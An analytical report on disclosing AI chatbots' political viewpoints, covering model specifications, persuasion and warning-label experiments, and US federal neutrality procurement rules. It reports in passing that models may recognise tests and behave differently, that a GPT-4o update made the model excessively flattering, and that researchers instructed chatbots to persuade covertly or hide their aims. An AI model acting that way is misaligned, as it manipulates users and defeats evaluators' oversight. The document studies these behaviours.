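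The company was pleasantly surprised by how often its contributors reached real consensus once they had written down the trade-offs precisely. The consensus may have resulted as much from who the contributors were as from the method, because people who chose to work for the same AI company probably agree about intellectual freedom more often than a random sample of its users would.

Some critics question whether companies should write such documents at all. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite Gilad Abiri's *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) as a critique of the authority of constitutions and specifications. The companies invite this objection by using political terms. OpenAI compares its Spec to a written constitution with case law to settle difficult cases, and Anthropic uses the word "constitution" in its document's title. Citizens can normally vote for the people who amend a constitution,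 and independent judges interpret it, whereas OpenAI writes and amends its Spec, trains models on it and runs the main tests of whether they comply.

OpenAI reasonably replies that somebody has to decide whether a model helps with the tobacco plan, and that if nobody writes the decision down, the company or the model still makes it, but outsiders can't debate it. The company also says it avoids training models to obey only instructions that serve OpenAI's idea of the social good, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* released the spec into the public domain, so a rival, a government or a church could rewrite the rules for its own model.

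Publishing the rules addresses the complaint about secrecy better than the complaint about authority. Users can read the rules and object to them, but they can't overrule the people who wrote them. Few of those who dislike the rules could afford to train a competitive model under different ones.

### Models with an openly stated position

Some developers say openly whose language or outlook they want their model to reflect. One example is Te Hiku Media, which develops Māori models. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe the corpus as taonga (Māori for something treasured). The community governs it under the Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, so the people whose language it is decide what others may do with the data.

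The makers of EuroLLM and the Dutch model GPT-NL chose their training data with a European viewpoint in mind. The developers of the German model Teuken had a similar aim.

These developers disclose whose writing they wanted the model to learn from and why, which large companies mostly withhold. According to Murray-Rust and colleagues, datasheets and other documents about the corpus often convey this kind of position. A behaviour specification like OpenAI's instead describes the answers the company wants, whatever text the model learned from.

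Knowing which community a model is for doesn't tell users how it will answer questions that divide that community. Māori speakers disagree with one another about politics, and people could cite "European values" on either side of an argument about migration or religious dress. A Dutch voter who learns that a model has a European viewpoint can reasonably expect it to know more about her country's institutions, but she can't infer whether it favours higher taxes. To inform her about that, the developer would need to publish its policy on disputed topics and test the model's answers, as it would for a model that claimed to be neutral.

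The hidden heritage problem also applies to descriptions of training data. Suppose a developer builds a corpus entirely from European writing, then saves money by fine-tuning the model on answers from an American chatbot. The developer's description of the corpus would be accurate, but the model might have learned how to handle a question about gun ownership from the American answers. Chae and colleagues propose a standard card that lists such influences, including any models whose output a developer used for training. For people who choose a model because of its origin, this information could matter more than the size of the corpus.

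Users of a model openly built for a particular group or viewpoint, such as a Māori model, know that specific people made it for a purpose and can ask who they were, even if it has little documentation. A general-purpose chatbot with a calm, impersonal style gives its users less reason to ask who made it.

### Whether models follow their specifications

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and gives several reasons. Training may lag behind changes to the Spec. It can also teach a model something that contradicts the rules, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

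OpenAI's document usually describes behaviour somewhere between the present and about three months ahead, so a rule read in March may describe a model that won't exist until June. The company has good reasons to publish its plans, but readers can't tell from the rule alone whether a bad answer is a malfunction or the model isn't yet meant to follow the rule. A statement like Ballot Desk's, which is invented, avoids this problem by listing the intended and measured stances in separate rows.

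In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe OpenAI's own test of compliance. It presents models with scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a small number of examples. The results for three models, all since superseded, were:

| Model | Compliance with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

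The failure rate fell by more than half between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI believes the improvement is real, though it notes a small distortion from judging older models by newer rules. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points lower than GPT-5 Thinking. That difference is too small to show much, but it suggests that a newer model won't automatically follow the document more closely.

An overall score is a poor measure of how a model handles political viewpoints. If 2% of the scenarios concerned political objectivity, a model could fail every one of them and still score 98%. OpenAI has published results for each section of its Model Spec, which are more useful to someone who cares mainly about objectivity. But these results come from a small set of scenarios that the company wrote, so they don't show how often users encounter violations.

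Murray-Rust and colleagues are gloomier, citing an outside audit for the claim that models "commonly fail to follow their constitutions". This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, since a model with 89% compliance breaks its rules in about one test out of nine. Whether that counts as common depends on which rules it breaks, because quietly favouring one candidate is serious even if it happens rarely, while formatting a table wrongly is only a nuisance.

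Outsiders have trouble checking for themselves. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that people may not notice some violations, such as manipulation. They may not notice a slanted summary either. Tests can also miss what happens in very long conversations. A model might answer a single question about rent caps even-handedly but adopt the user's opinion after two hours of friendly talk.

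GovAI adds that companies sometimes evaluate models under tight deadlines, and that models are getting better at recognising their situation, which could make it harder to get them to misbehave in a test. Incident reports help with both problems because they describe what a model did with actual users. OpenAI published one after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. A company can only publish such a report if it notices the fault and is willing to discuss it, and excessive flattery is much easier to notice than a slight lean to the left or right.

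A specification can be useful even when the model doesn't always follow it. OpenAI says that a clear public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug". If ChatGPT writes a speech for rent caps but refuses to write one against them, a landlord can point to the specification's default on objectivity and report a fault. Without the document, the company could tell him that the model was working as designed, and he would have no way to show otherwise.

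## How disclosure affects the people who use a model

The landlord can use a specification to report a fault only if he has found, read and understood the document. Most of what researchers know about readers of such documents comes from interviews. Their larger experiments test a different kind of disclosure, a short notice that people see just before they talk with a chatbot.

### Whether people read and understand documentation

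Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 10 experts and then 20 analysts for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022). The analysts used AI models at work but had no university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Each person thought aloud while reading the Hugging Face card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. All 10 experts doubted that a non-expert would understand the card or know how to act on it. They complained about the amount of text and about terms such as "precision" and "recall". One expert's students had needed a cheat sheet for these terms. Another expert pointed out that some people open documentation only when they run into a problem.

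The card described its training data as "fairly neutral". One expert asked what that even meant, and another considered such statements a cop-out, because readers learn from them only that "there is some bias somewhere".

The researchers then built an interactive card that let readers type in their own sentences, compare the model's accuracy for different groups, and open the technical details only if they wanted them. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand than the ordinary card, but they always saw it second, after a demonstration by its designers. The interviews also recorded what analysts thought of the card, not whether they drew the right conclusions from it. An interactive card would still suit a viewpoint disclosure, since a reader could ask a model for speeches for and against a rent cap and compare them.

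*AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Brooks, Huang and Mace, 2024) proposed separate cards in plain language for policymakers. As an example, Brooks, Huang and Mace rewrote parts of Meta's card for Llama 3.1, which called the model "an auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture". They instead explain that the model predicts relationships between pieces of text. Their version is much easier to read, but it adds that no human manually monitored the training of the base model, a claim that isn't in the passages they were simplifying. Meta wrote that it tuned the model to match "human preferences", and neither version identifies the humans. The proposed card has entries for purpose, data, performance, limitations and biases, effects on society, and foreign competitors, but none for intended viewpoint. The paper doesn't report any testing of the card on policymakers.

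A shorter model card isn't necessarily better, because shortening a card may change how far readers trust the model even when the model stays the same. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) cites tests in which Bracamonte and colleagues gave non-experts shorter and longer cards, and reports that length is linked both to how well people understand a card and to how far they trust the AI.

*How do we raise media bias awareness effectively*, a 2022 study, tested several ways to help people notice bias in news articles. A warning beforehand and annotations in the text both made readers more aware of biased reporting. A label giving the article's political classification didn't, although it affected where readers placed the article politically. None of these aids had a general effect on readers' opinions about the topic. Readers also rated articles they agreed with as less biased. If people treat chatbots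 the same way, the label "conservative" might help them place a model politically without helping them notice the slant in a particular answer.

### Labels that identify AI

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. This kind of notice is the most common, but it doesn't disclose whose viewpoints the model reflects, and two experiments suggest it does little to protect people from persuasion.

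In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, which is indistinguishable from zero. It also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

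*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, tested a label in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked with a chatbot promoting a policy for a campaign. The researchers chose 60 policies on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive in earlier research. They told the model to use facts and evidence and to hide its aim. The conversation moved people's opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, and by 13.1 points with a label before the chat and a banner throughout.

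Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label was redundant, because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Redundancy can't explain why the label had no detectable effect in the earlier study by Gallegos and colleagues. When readers in that study were not told who the author was, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, so the label gave most people new information. Readers may have judged the argument on its merits.

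### Disclosing an intention to persuade

A third group of the British participants saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to conceal its goal. Opinions in this group moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. The chatbot was the same for every group, and its software had no information about which notice a person had seen.

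People who read the instructions wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label, argued back more in their own minds, and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. People would therefore judge an honest campaign more harshly than a secretive one, which gives deployers a reason to describe their aims vaguely or falsely. For this reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making such disclosures binding and auditable.

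The notice combined several facts, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Learning that a chatbot was told to hide its purpose would probably make most people suspicious, whatever position it argued for. A company that openly configures a chatbot to support renters would have no such instruction to disclose, so its notice might have a weaker effect.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) separated disclosing the direction of a slant from giving a more general warning, in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. Both models were instructed to argue people out of their existing views. The general warning explained that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy, that someone can prompt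 them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may present only one side. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way their chatbot would argue.

Overall, warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, give or take about 11 percentage points. The absolute effect was modest, roughly two points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

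Users may still need to know a slant's direction. The test was imprecise, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that naming the direction could have added or removed about three points, nearly as much as the general warning's entire effect. The chatbots also argued openly, so people could tell which side they were on from the first reply. The direction is much harder to spot when a model leans slightly in its choice of facts, and a notice that named it might be more useful then.

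### Resistance to accurate corrections

If people discount whatever a slanted chatbot tells them, they may also reject true claims. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans. Each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1 with instructions to remain truthful, tried over three rounds to persuade each person of the economists' view.

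Some people read a warning before the conversation, and the researchers' February preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, gives the wording. One version said that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and recommended treating them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". Another said that the training data leaned towards the party the reader opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party, and details about him such as a political donation.

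| What people read before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| AI systems may be biased | About 1.17 |
| This one leans towards the other party | 0.93 |
| This one leans towards the other party, plus details about Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced the correction by 28%, with a range of 16% to 40%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people who had strongly held the mistaken belief abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those given the strongest warning. Most of the correction remained, so people could still be persuaded despite the warnings. But the warnings made people slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general and less willing to have another conversation that challenged their opinions.

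The warnings worked on members of both parties, although Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right. The researchers used real donations and authentic photographs, but the two descriptions can't both fairly summarize one model's overall slant. A misleading notice can evidently change people's reactions too, so a rival or a politician could use one to discredit a model that gives accurate answers.

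The general caution about bias had no detectable effect here, whereas the general warning that Orchinik and Rand used cut persuasion by nearly half. The wording may explain the difference. The caution described an imperfect product whose makers were trying to be fair, while the warning described something that a person could use to manipulate the reader. The comparison is only suggestive, because the topics and the models' tasks also differed. Still, the caution resembles the sentence about possible bias that developers often put in model cards, which is a reason to doubt that such a sentence has much effect.

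Disclosure thus creates a conflict between protecting people from persuasion and correcting their mistakes. People who knew that the British campaign's chatbot had instructions to persuade them argued back, which protected them. People who believed that ChatGPT favoured the other party also argued back, and held on to more of their mistakes. The notice did not help either group work out which arguments were sound.

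Whether a notice does more good than harm depends on how many of the conversations are manipulative. Suppose a notice cuts manipulative persuasion by 48% and accurate correction by 28%, and that both kinds of conversation would otherwise change people's minds by the same amount. The notice would then prevent more harm than it caused only if at least 37% of the conversations were manipulative. This calculation is rough because the percentages come from different notices and topics, and someone might care more about preventing manipulation than about correcting mistakes. But it suggests that a strong warning belongs on a chatbot that a campaign has told to persuade people, not on every chatbot.

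Orchinik and Rand found that their warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. This is encouraging, but trust only partly measures the harm a warning can do, because people can trust chatbots as much as before and still reject a correct explanation of trade deficits.

People may also disagree about which conversations correct a misconception. One of the six "misconceptions" was that limits on rent increases improve the supply and quality of affordable housing. An economist may see the chatbot's reply as accurate information, while a tenants' union may see it as the slant that users should be warned about. Whoever writes the notice has to decide which way to describe it.

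### When warnings fail

Other experiments found that notices offered little or no protection. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers of e-books each chose one to keep from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book when an ordinary search page placed these books near the top, and 61.2% did when a chatbot promoted them. Another group learned in advance that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. 55.5% still chose one, which isn't a statistically significant reduction from 61.2%.

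Random choice would have produced about 20%, so the notice removed roughly a seventh of the chatbot's influence. People may have cared less about being steered towards a novel than towards a political opinion, and a sponsored book can still be good. Many also failed to connect the label with the chatbot's advice. After the experiment, the researchers revealed which books they had sponsored and let people swap their book for a dollar. The share who kept their book fell by five points even in the group that had seen the labels all along.

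Warnings also failed with software that suggests how to finish a sentence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with slanted suggestions, and their opinions moved towards the slant. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that explaining the bias before or after the task didn't reduce the effect. The participants were unaware that their opinions had changed. People may feel that an idea is their own when they write the sentence themselves, which would make a warning about somebody else's bias less effective.

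Noticing a slant without help doesn't seem to protect people either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed unfamiliar policies and a city budget with a model that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points. About 54% of those who used a slanted model recognised that it was biased, and it influenced them about as much as it influenced the rest. This is weaker evidence than a randomised warning would provide. The sample was small, and the researchers asked about bias only after the tasks, so some people may not have considered it until then.

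A model can be slanted without telling users anything false. In an exploratory study, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), three chatbots gave 336 Americans the same facts about defence spending but framed them differently. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the two slanted ones moved people's preferences in the intended directions. Some people whose values clashed with the chatbot's framing became more committed to their original position, though nobody had warned them about the framing. A notice that only advises users to check for errors wouldn't help here, because the facts are correct.

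### Persuasion in everyday use

Most of these experiments paid people to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to normal use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from three American states spent four weeks getting used to. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters had a version that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

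The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the study, some people who had been using the ordinary version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The hidden arguments would have shifted it by about one point, an estimate too small to distinguish from zero.

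This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economics. The arguments were also brief. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income heard more of its arguments but weren't measurably more persuaded.

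The study included no notices, but its results are relevant to what notices could achieve. If a hidden instruction barely changes opinions, a warning has little influence to remove, and laboratory results exaggerate the benefit of warnings for the average user. Participants became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect such a campaign by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and watching for changes in the answers.

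This reassurance has limits. A model's own slant can affect its answers on hundreds of subjects, not just one, and the researchers had told their chatbot to be restrained. A shift of one point could decide a close election. Some people do start long political conversations. A voter who spends half an hour asking a chatbot about a rent-cap proposal is in much the same position as the participants who had the open conversation, except that she chose the topic and may assume the chatbot is impartial. A notice could matter far more to her than to someone asking for a recipe.

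### How to test a viewpoint statement

None of these experiments tested a model card, which is on a website that most users never visit. They showed people notices just before or during a task. Most of the models were instructed to persuade, whereas a viewpoint disclosure usually describes a slant that nobody told the model to have. Most of the studies also measured the effect of only one conversation, immediately afterwards, and people may stop noticing a warning after seeing it many times.

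A direct test would use an ordinary chatbot with a small, measured slant and no instruction to change anyone's mind. Its makers would write a short statement, like the invented one for Ballot Desk, giving the slant's direction, its size and the subjects it affects. Researchers would randomly divide volunteers into five groups. Over several weeks, the volunteers would use the chatbot for their own purposes and ask it a few assigned political questions.

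| What the group sees | What the researchers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| No statement | How far the slant moves people without disclosure |
| A link to the full statement | How many people open it, and for how long |
| "This model may be biased", before the first conversation | Whether a vague caution has any effect |
| The measured slant, before the first conversation | Whether specific information works better |
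| The measured slant, beside every political answer | Whether the timing matters |

On some of the assigned questions, the chatbot should give a correct answer that many people don't expect. On the others, it should leave out an important fact. A good statement would make people more likely to look for the missing fact without making them reject the correct answers. If the researchers measured only how much opinions moved, as most of the persuasion experiments did, they would count rejecting a correct answer as a success too. Afterwards, they would have to give everyone the omitted facts.

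They should also test whether people understood the statement, for example by asking which way the model leans on housing and whether that affects its answers about population figures. The interview guide in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question asking readers of test results what they are trying to decide. The same question would help here, because a clear statement can still be irrelevant to the reader's decision.

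The group with only a link might have to be very large, because few of its members might read the statement. If the statement changed readers' opinions by six points on a 100-point scale but only 5% of the group opened it, the average effect would be 0.3 points. If opinions vary about as much as they did in the British study, detecting a six-point effect would take roughly 270 people per group, and detecting a 0.3-point effect would take more than 100,000. It would be more practical to use the link to measure how many people read the statement, and the groups that see it automatically to measure how reading it changes opinions.

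Finally, the researchers could let people choose between two chatbots that lean in opposite directions, each with a statement attached. One task might be to write a speech for a tenants' meeting, and another to find out how a rent cap would affect housing supply. A supporter of rent caps who used the statements well might pick the chatbot that leans her way for the speech, but consult both about housing supply. If most people picked the one that leaned their way for both tasks, they would mainly be using the statements to avoid disagreement.

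## How governments use and enforce viewpoint disclosures

The US government requires companies that sell it language models to make them neutral and provide documents about their neutrality, because civil servants and people who ask questions on an agency's website usually can't switch to another chatbot if they dislike the slant of the one the agency bought. The government has much less control over what developers tell everyone else. For that, it relies mainly on laws against deceiving customers, and the Constitution limits how far any government in the US can force a company to describe its model's viewpoint.

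### The neutrality rule in Executive Order 14319

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), or Executive Order 14319, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

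The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Its only example of a dogma is DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers, with an exception for judgments that the user prompts or that are in some other way "readily accessible to the end user".

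The first half of the exception covers judgments that the user prompts, for example by asking for a speech in favour of rent caps. The second half covers judgments that are "readily accessible". The order doesn't define that term, but it refers elsewhere to a requirement in this principle "to be transparent about ideological judgments". It directs the White House budget office to let vendors meet that requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. So a developer that deliberately gave its model a political stance could argue that it had complied by publishing the stance, which is close to what advocates of disclosure recommend.

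The exception applies only to the second sentence, so disclosure may not be enough. Suppose the tenants' union offered its chatbot to a federal housing agency, with a notice on every page that it sides with renters. The union would have made its judgments accessible, but the chatbot still wouldn't be a neutral, nonpartisan tool. The wording supports arguments both for and against buying it. An official in favor could argue that an openly stated judgment doesn't "manipulate" anyone. An official opposed could argue that the exception covers a few disputed judgments in an otherwise neutral model, not a model built for advocacy.

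It is also unclear who needs access. The exception mentions the end user, but vendors normally send their documents to the agency. A person who asks an agency's chatbot about housing benefits won't see a system prompt stored in a contract file. A chat window link to the prompt would fit the wording much better.

The word "intentionally" narrows the ban on encoding judgments. Ceron and colleagues found a left lean in the training corpora of three models, but such a lean may come from what people publish rather than from a developer's decision. It would then probably fall outside the second sentence, though an official could still object to it under the first. This gives developers a reason not to test their models, because a developer that has never tested for slant can more easily say that any slant is unintentional.

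The order doesn't apply to models that companies sell to the public, and it advises the government to be "hesitant to regulate" how privately sold models work. But its idea of bias is lopsided. Its account of DEI includes incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and it names no dogma associated with the right. Vendors can easily guess that officials are likelier to look for left-leaning bias than right-leaning bias.

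### What agencies must request from vendors

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, turned the order into instructions in December 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things whenever they seek to buy a language model:

- an acceptable use policy
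- a model card, system card or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

A vendor could provide all four without disclosing a viewpoint. The memo's description of what cards typically contain lists a summary of the training process, known risks and test scores, but not political stance. Anthropic's long card for Claude Fable 5.1 has only a couple of relevant pages, and many other developers' cards have none.

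Agencies may ask for more information if they need it, and the memo suggests they may need it for models the public uses. These optional items are much closer to a viewpoint disclosure than the required ones.

| What an agency may also request | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| System prompts, especially instructions for incomplete, contradictory or disputed information | The stance the developer or vendor intended |
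| Types of output that filters restrict | Subjects the model avoids |
| Results and methods of bias tests, such as paired political prompts | The stance its answers show |
| Scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, sometimes in several languages | Whether the results depend on wording or language |
| Training carried out outside the United States, and where | Whose judgments the model may have learned |
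| Changes made to comply with the rules of any government except the US federal one | Answers shaped by other governments' laws |
| Changes made by a vendor that didn't develop the model | The deployer's contribution |

The item on other governments' rules covers changes made for Chinese or European law, and its wording also covers changes made for an American state such as California. But it wouldn't require a developer to disclose that it had retrained its model to satisfy the White House. A civil servant might want to know about federal influence on a model's answers at least as much as about European influence.

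Vought excludes national security systems from the memo, but encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where feasible. He also excludes AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration. Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to free open-source models, but should check these models before using them. Agencies can vary their requests with the task. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for example, Vought says truthfulness will probably matter more than ideological neutrality.

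The order requires contracts to make the vendor pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time. The memo adds that agencies should describe the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a problem. One slanted answer therefore wouldn't normally be enough to end a contract.

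The word "material" also matters under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false statement material to a government payment can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant but doesn't by itself make the requirement material. A vendor that invented its bias test results would still risk far more than one whose honest results turned out to be too optimistic.

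The memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The executive order has no expiry date, and contracts signed under the memo could remain in force after the memo expires. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which must also give employees a way to report answers that violate the principles.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how much an agency can change the order's terms by writing its own contract clause. It repeats the order's exception in its definitions, but the clause that vendors sign allows a slant only when a user explicitly requests a perspective. Otherwise, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This covers unintentional slants as well as deliberate ones, and disclosing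 a slant wouldn't excuse it. The clause doesn't apply to the department's management and operating contracts, which it uses for most of its national laboratories.

### The General Services Administration's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that other agencies use, so its wording can affect many purchases. It published a first draft of an AI clause in March 2026, a second in June and a version for immediate use in the autumn.

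The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality. It copied much of the order's wording, including the reference to DEI, but left out the exception for judgments that the user prompts or can access. Read literally, it prohibited vendors from deliberately building in a partisan judgment, even if they disclosed it to every user.

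The same draft prohibited models from refusing to answer because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". This could have conflicted with neutrality. For example, Ballot Desk, the invented election chatbot, refuses to write campaign material for any party. This rule treats all parties equally, but it is also a discretionary policy, so a vendor with a similar rule might have had to drop it.

GSA announced the second draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and invited comments until August 3. The draft dropped the ban on refusals and the mention of DEI. But Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the neutrality requirement became stricter, because vendors now had to "ensure" compliance instead of making commercial efforts.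 The draft also listed ways a vendor might introduce a slant, including its choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents a model searches.

The June draft added some procedural protection for vendors. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it would make them liable for removal costs only if they failed to fix a problem after specific written notice. The government would have to give them enough information to understand its finding.

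In the autumn, GSA removed most of the neutrality wording. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" is gone. Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government can still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

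| | March draft | June draft | Autumn clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's main duty | Commercial efforts to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | Ensure truthfulness and neutrality | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government tests | At any time, with benchmarks it can keep secret | The same, but it must explain a finding of bias that it acts on | Still allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
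| Suspending the model | Until the vendor resolves the problem | Until the vendor resolves the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Reasonable costs, up to a percentage set for each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Notice of changes that materially increase bias | Within seven days | Within seven days | Within seven days |

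Critics say the clause doesn't define "unsolicited ideological content." The word "unsolicited" resembles the first half of the order's exception, since a user who asks for a partisan speech has solicited it. Nothing in the phrase corresponds to the second half, so an answer could fail the government's test even if it reflected a stance the vendor had published in full.

The phrase could also apply to accurate information. Suppose someone asks an agency's chatbot how to apply for a housing voucher, and it adds, unprompted, that most economists think rent caps reduce the housing supply. An economist might call this a relevant fact and a tenants' union might call it ideology, so the test result would depend on who wrote the grading instructions.

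GSA issued the new version as a "class deviation", which lets it use the clause before completing formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gives October 19, 2026 as the effective date and reports that GSA planned to add the clause to its main group of long-term contracts on November 6. The clause applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature, but not when a contractor uses AI only in its own internal systems.

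Despite the softer clause, the executive order still requires every agency to put the two principles into its contracts for language models, so other agencies' terms can be stricter than GSA's. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of October 20 in which John Tenaglia, the official responsible for defence contracting policy, tells buyers that they must comply with the White House's directives. He supplies three templates. The office that wants the AI uses the first to select transparency requirements, the second lists the documents vendors should submit with their bids, and the third provides wording for the contract. Buyers can adapt all three to the risk of a purchase, so two defence offices might ask for quite different evidence about the same model.

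### Arguments over neutrality as a contract term

The White House argues that agencies are obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. The case for this is good even if one dislikes the order's examples. Agencies serve citizens of every party, many of whom can't take their questions elsewhere. Buyers routinely specify what they want, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. The order also directed OMB to avoid being too prescriptive and to respect technical limits, and asking for a system prompt and test results is fairly undemanding compared with inspecting the model itself.

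Critics mostly object that the standard is vague. In August 2026, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn in urging GSA to remove principles they called "ill-defined". Vague terms matter more when the government is the buyer, because officials may want a model to favour the politicians they work for. A threat to suspend a large contract could persuade a developer to change accurate but unwelcome answers.

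GSA's autumn revision met some of these objections. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the result "a better balance" but thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but is concerned that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of the principles and said the changes showed how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement had been.

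Companies that sell products based on another firm's model raise the most practical objection. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, argues in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that these companies can't guarantee a model's neutrality, because it depends mostly on training they didn't carry out. The June draft let a contractor rely on a written assurance from the developer or pass the clause's duties on to the developer. The coalition replies that large developers sell on standard terms and don't sign assurances for individual customers. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir, which supplies software platforms to the government, also objected, calling it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything another company's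 model does.

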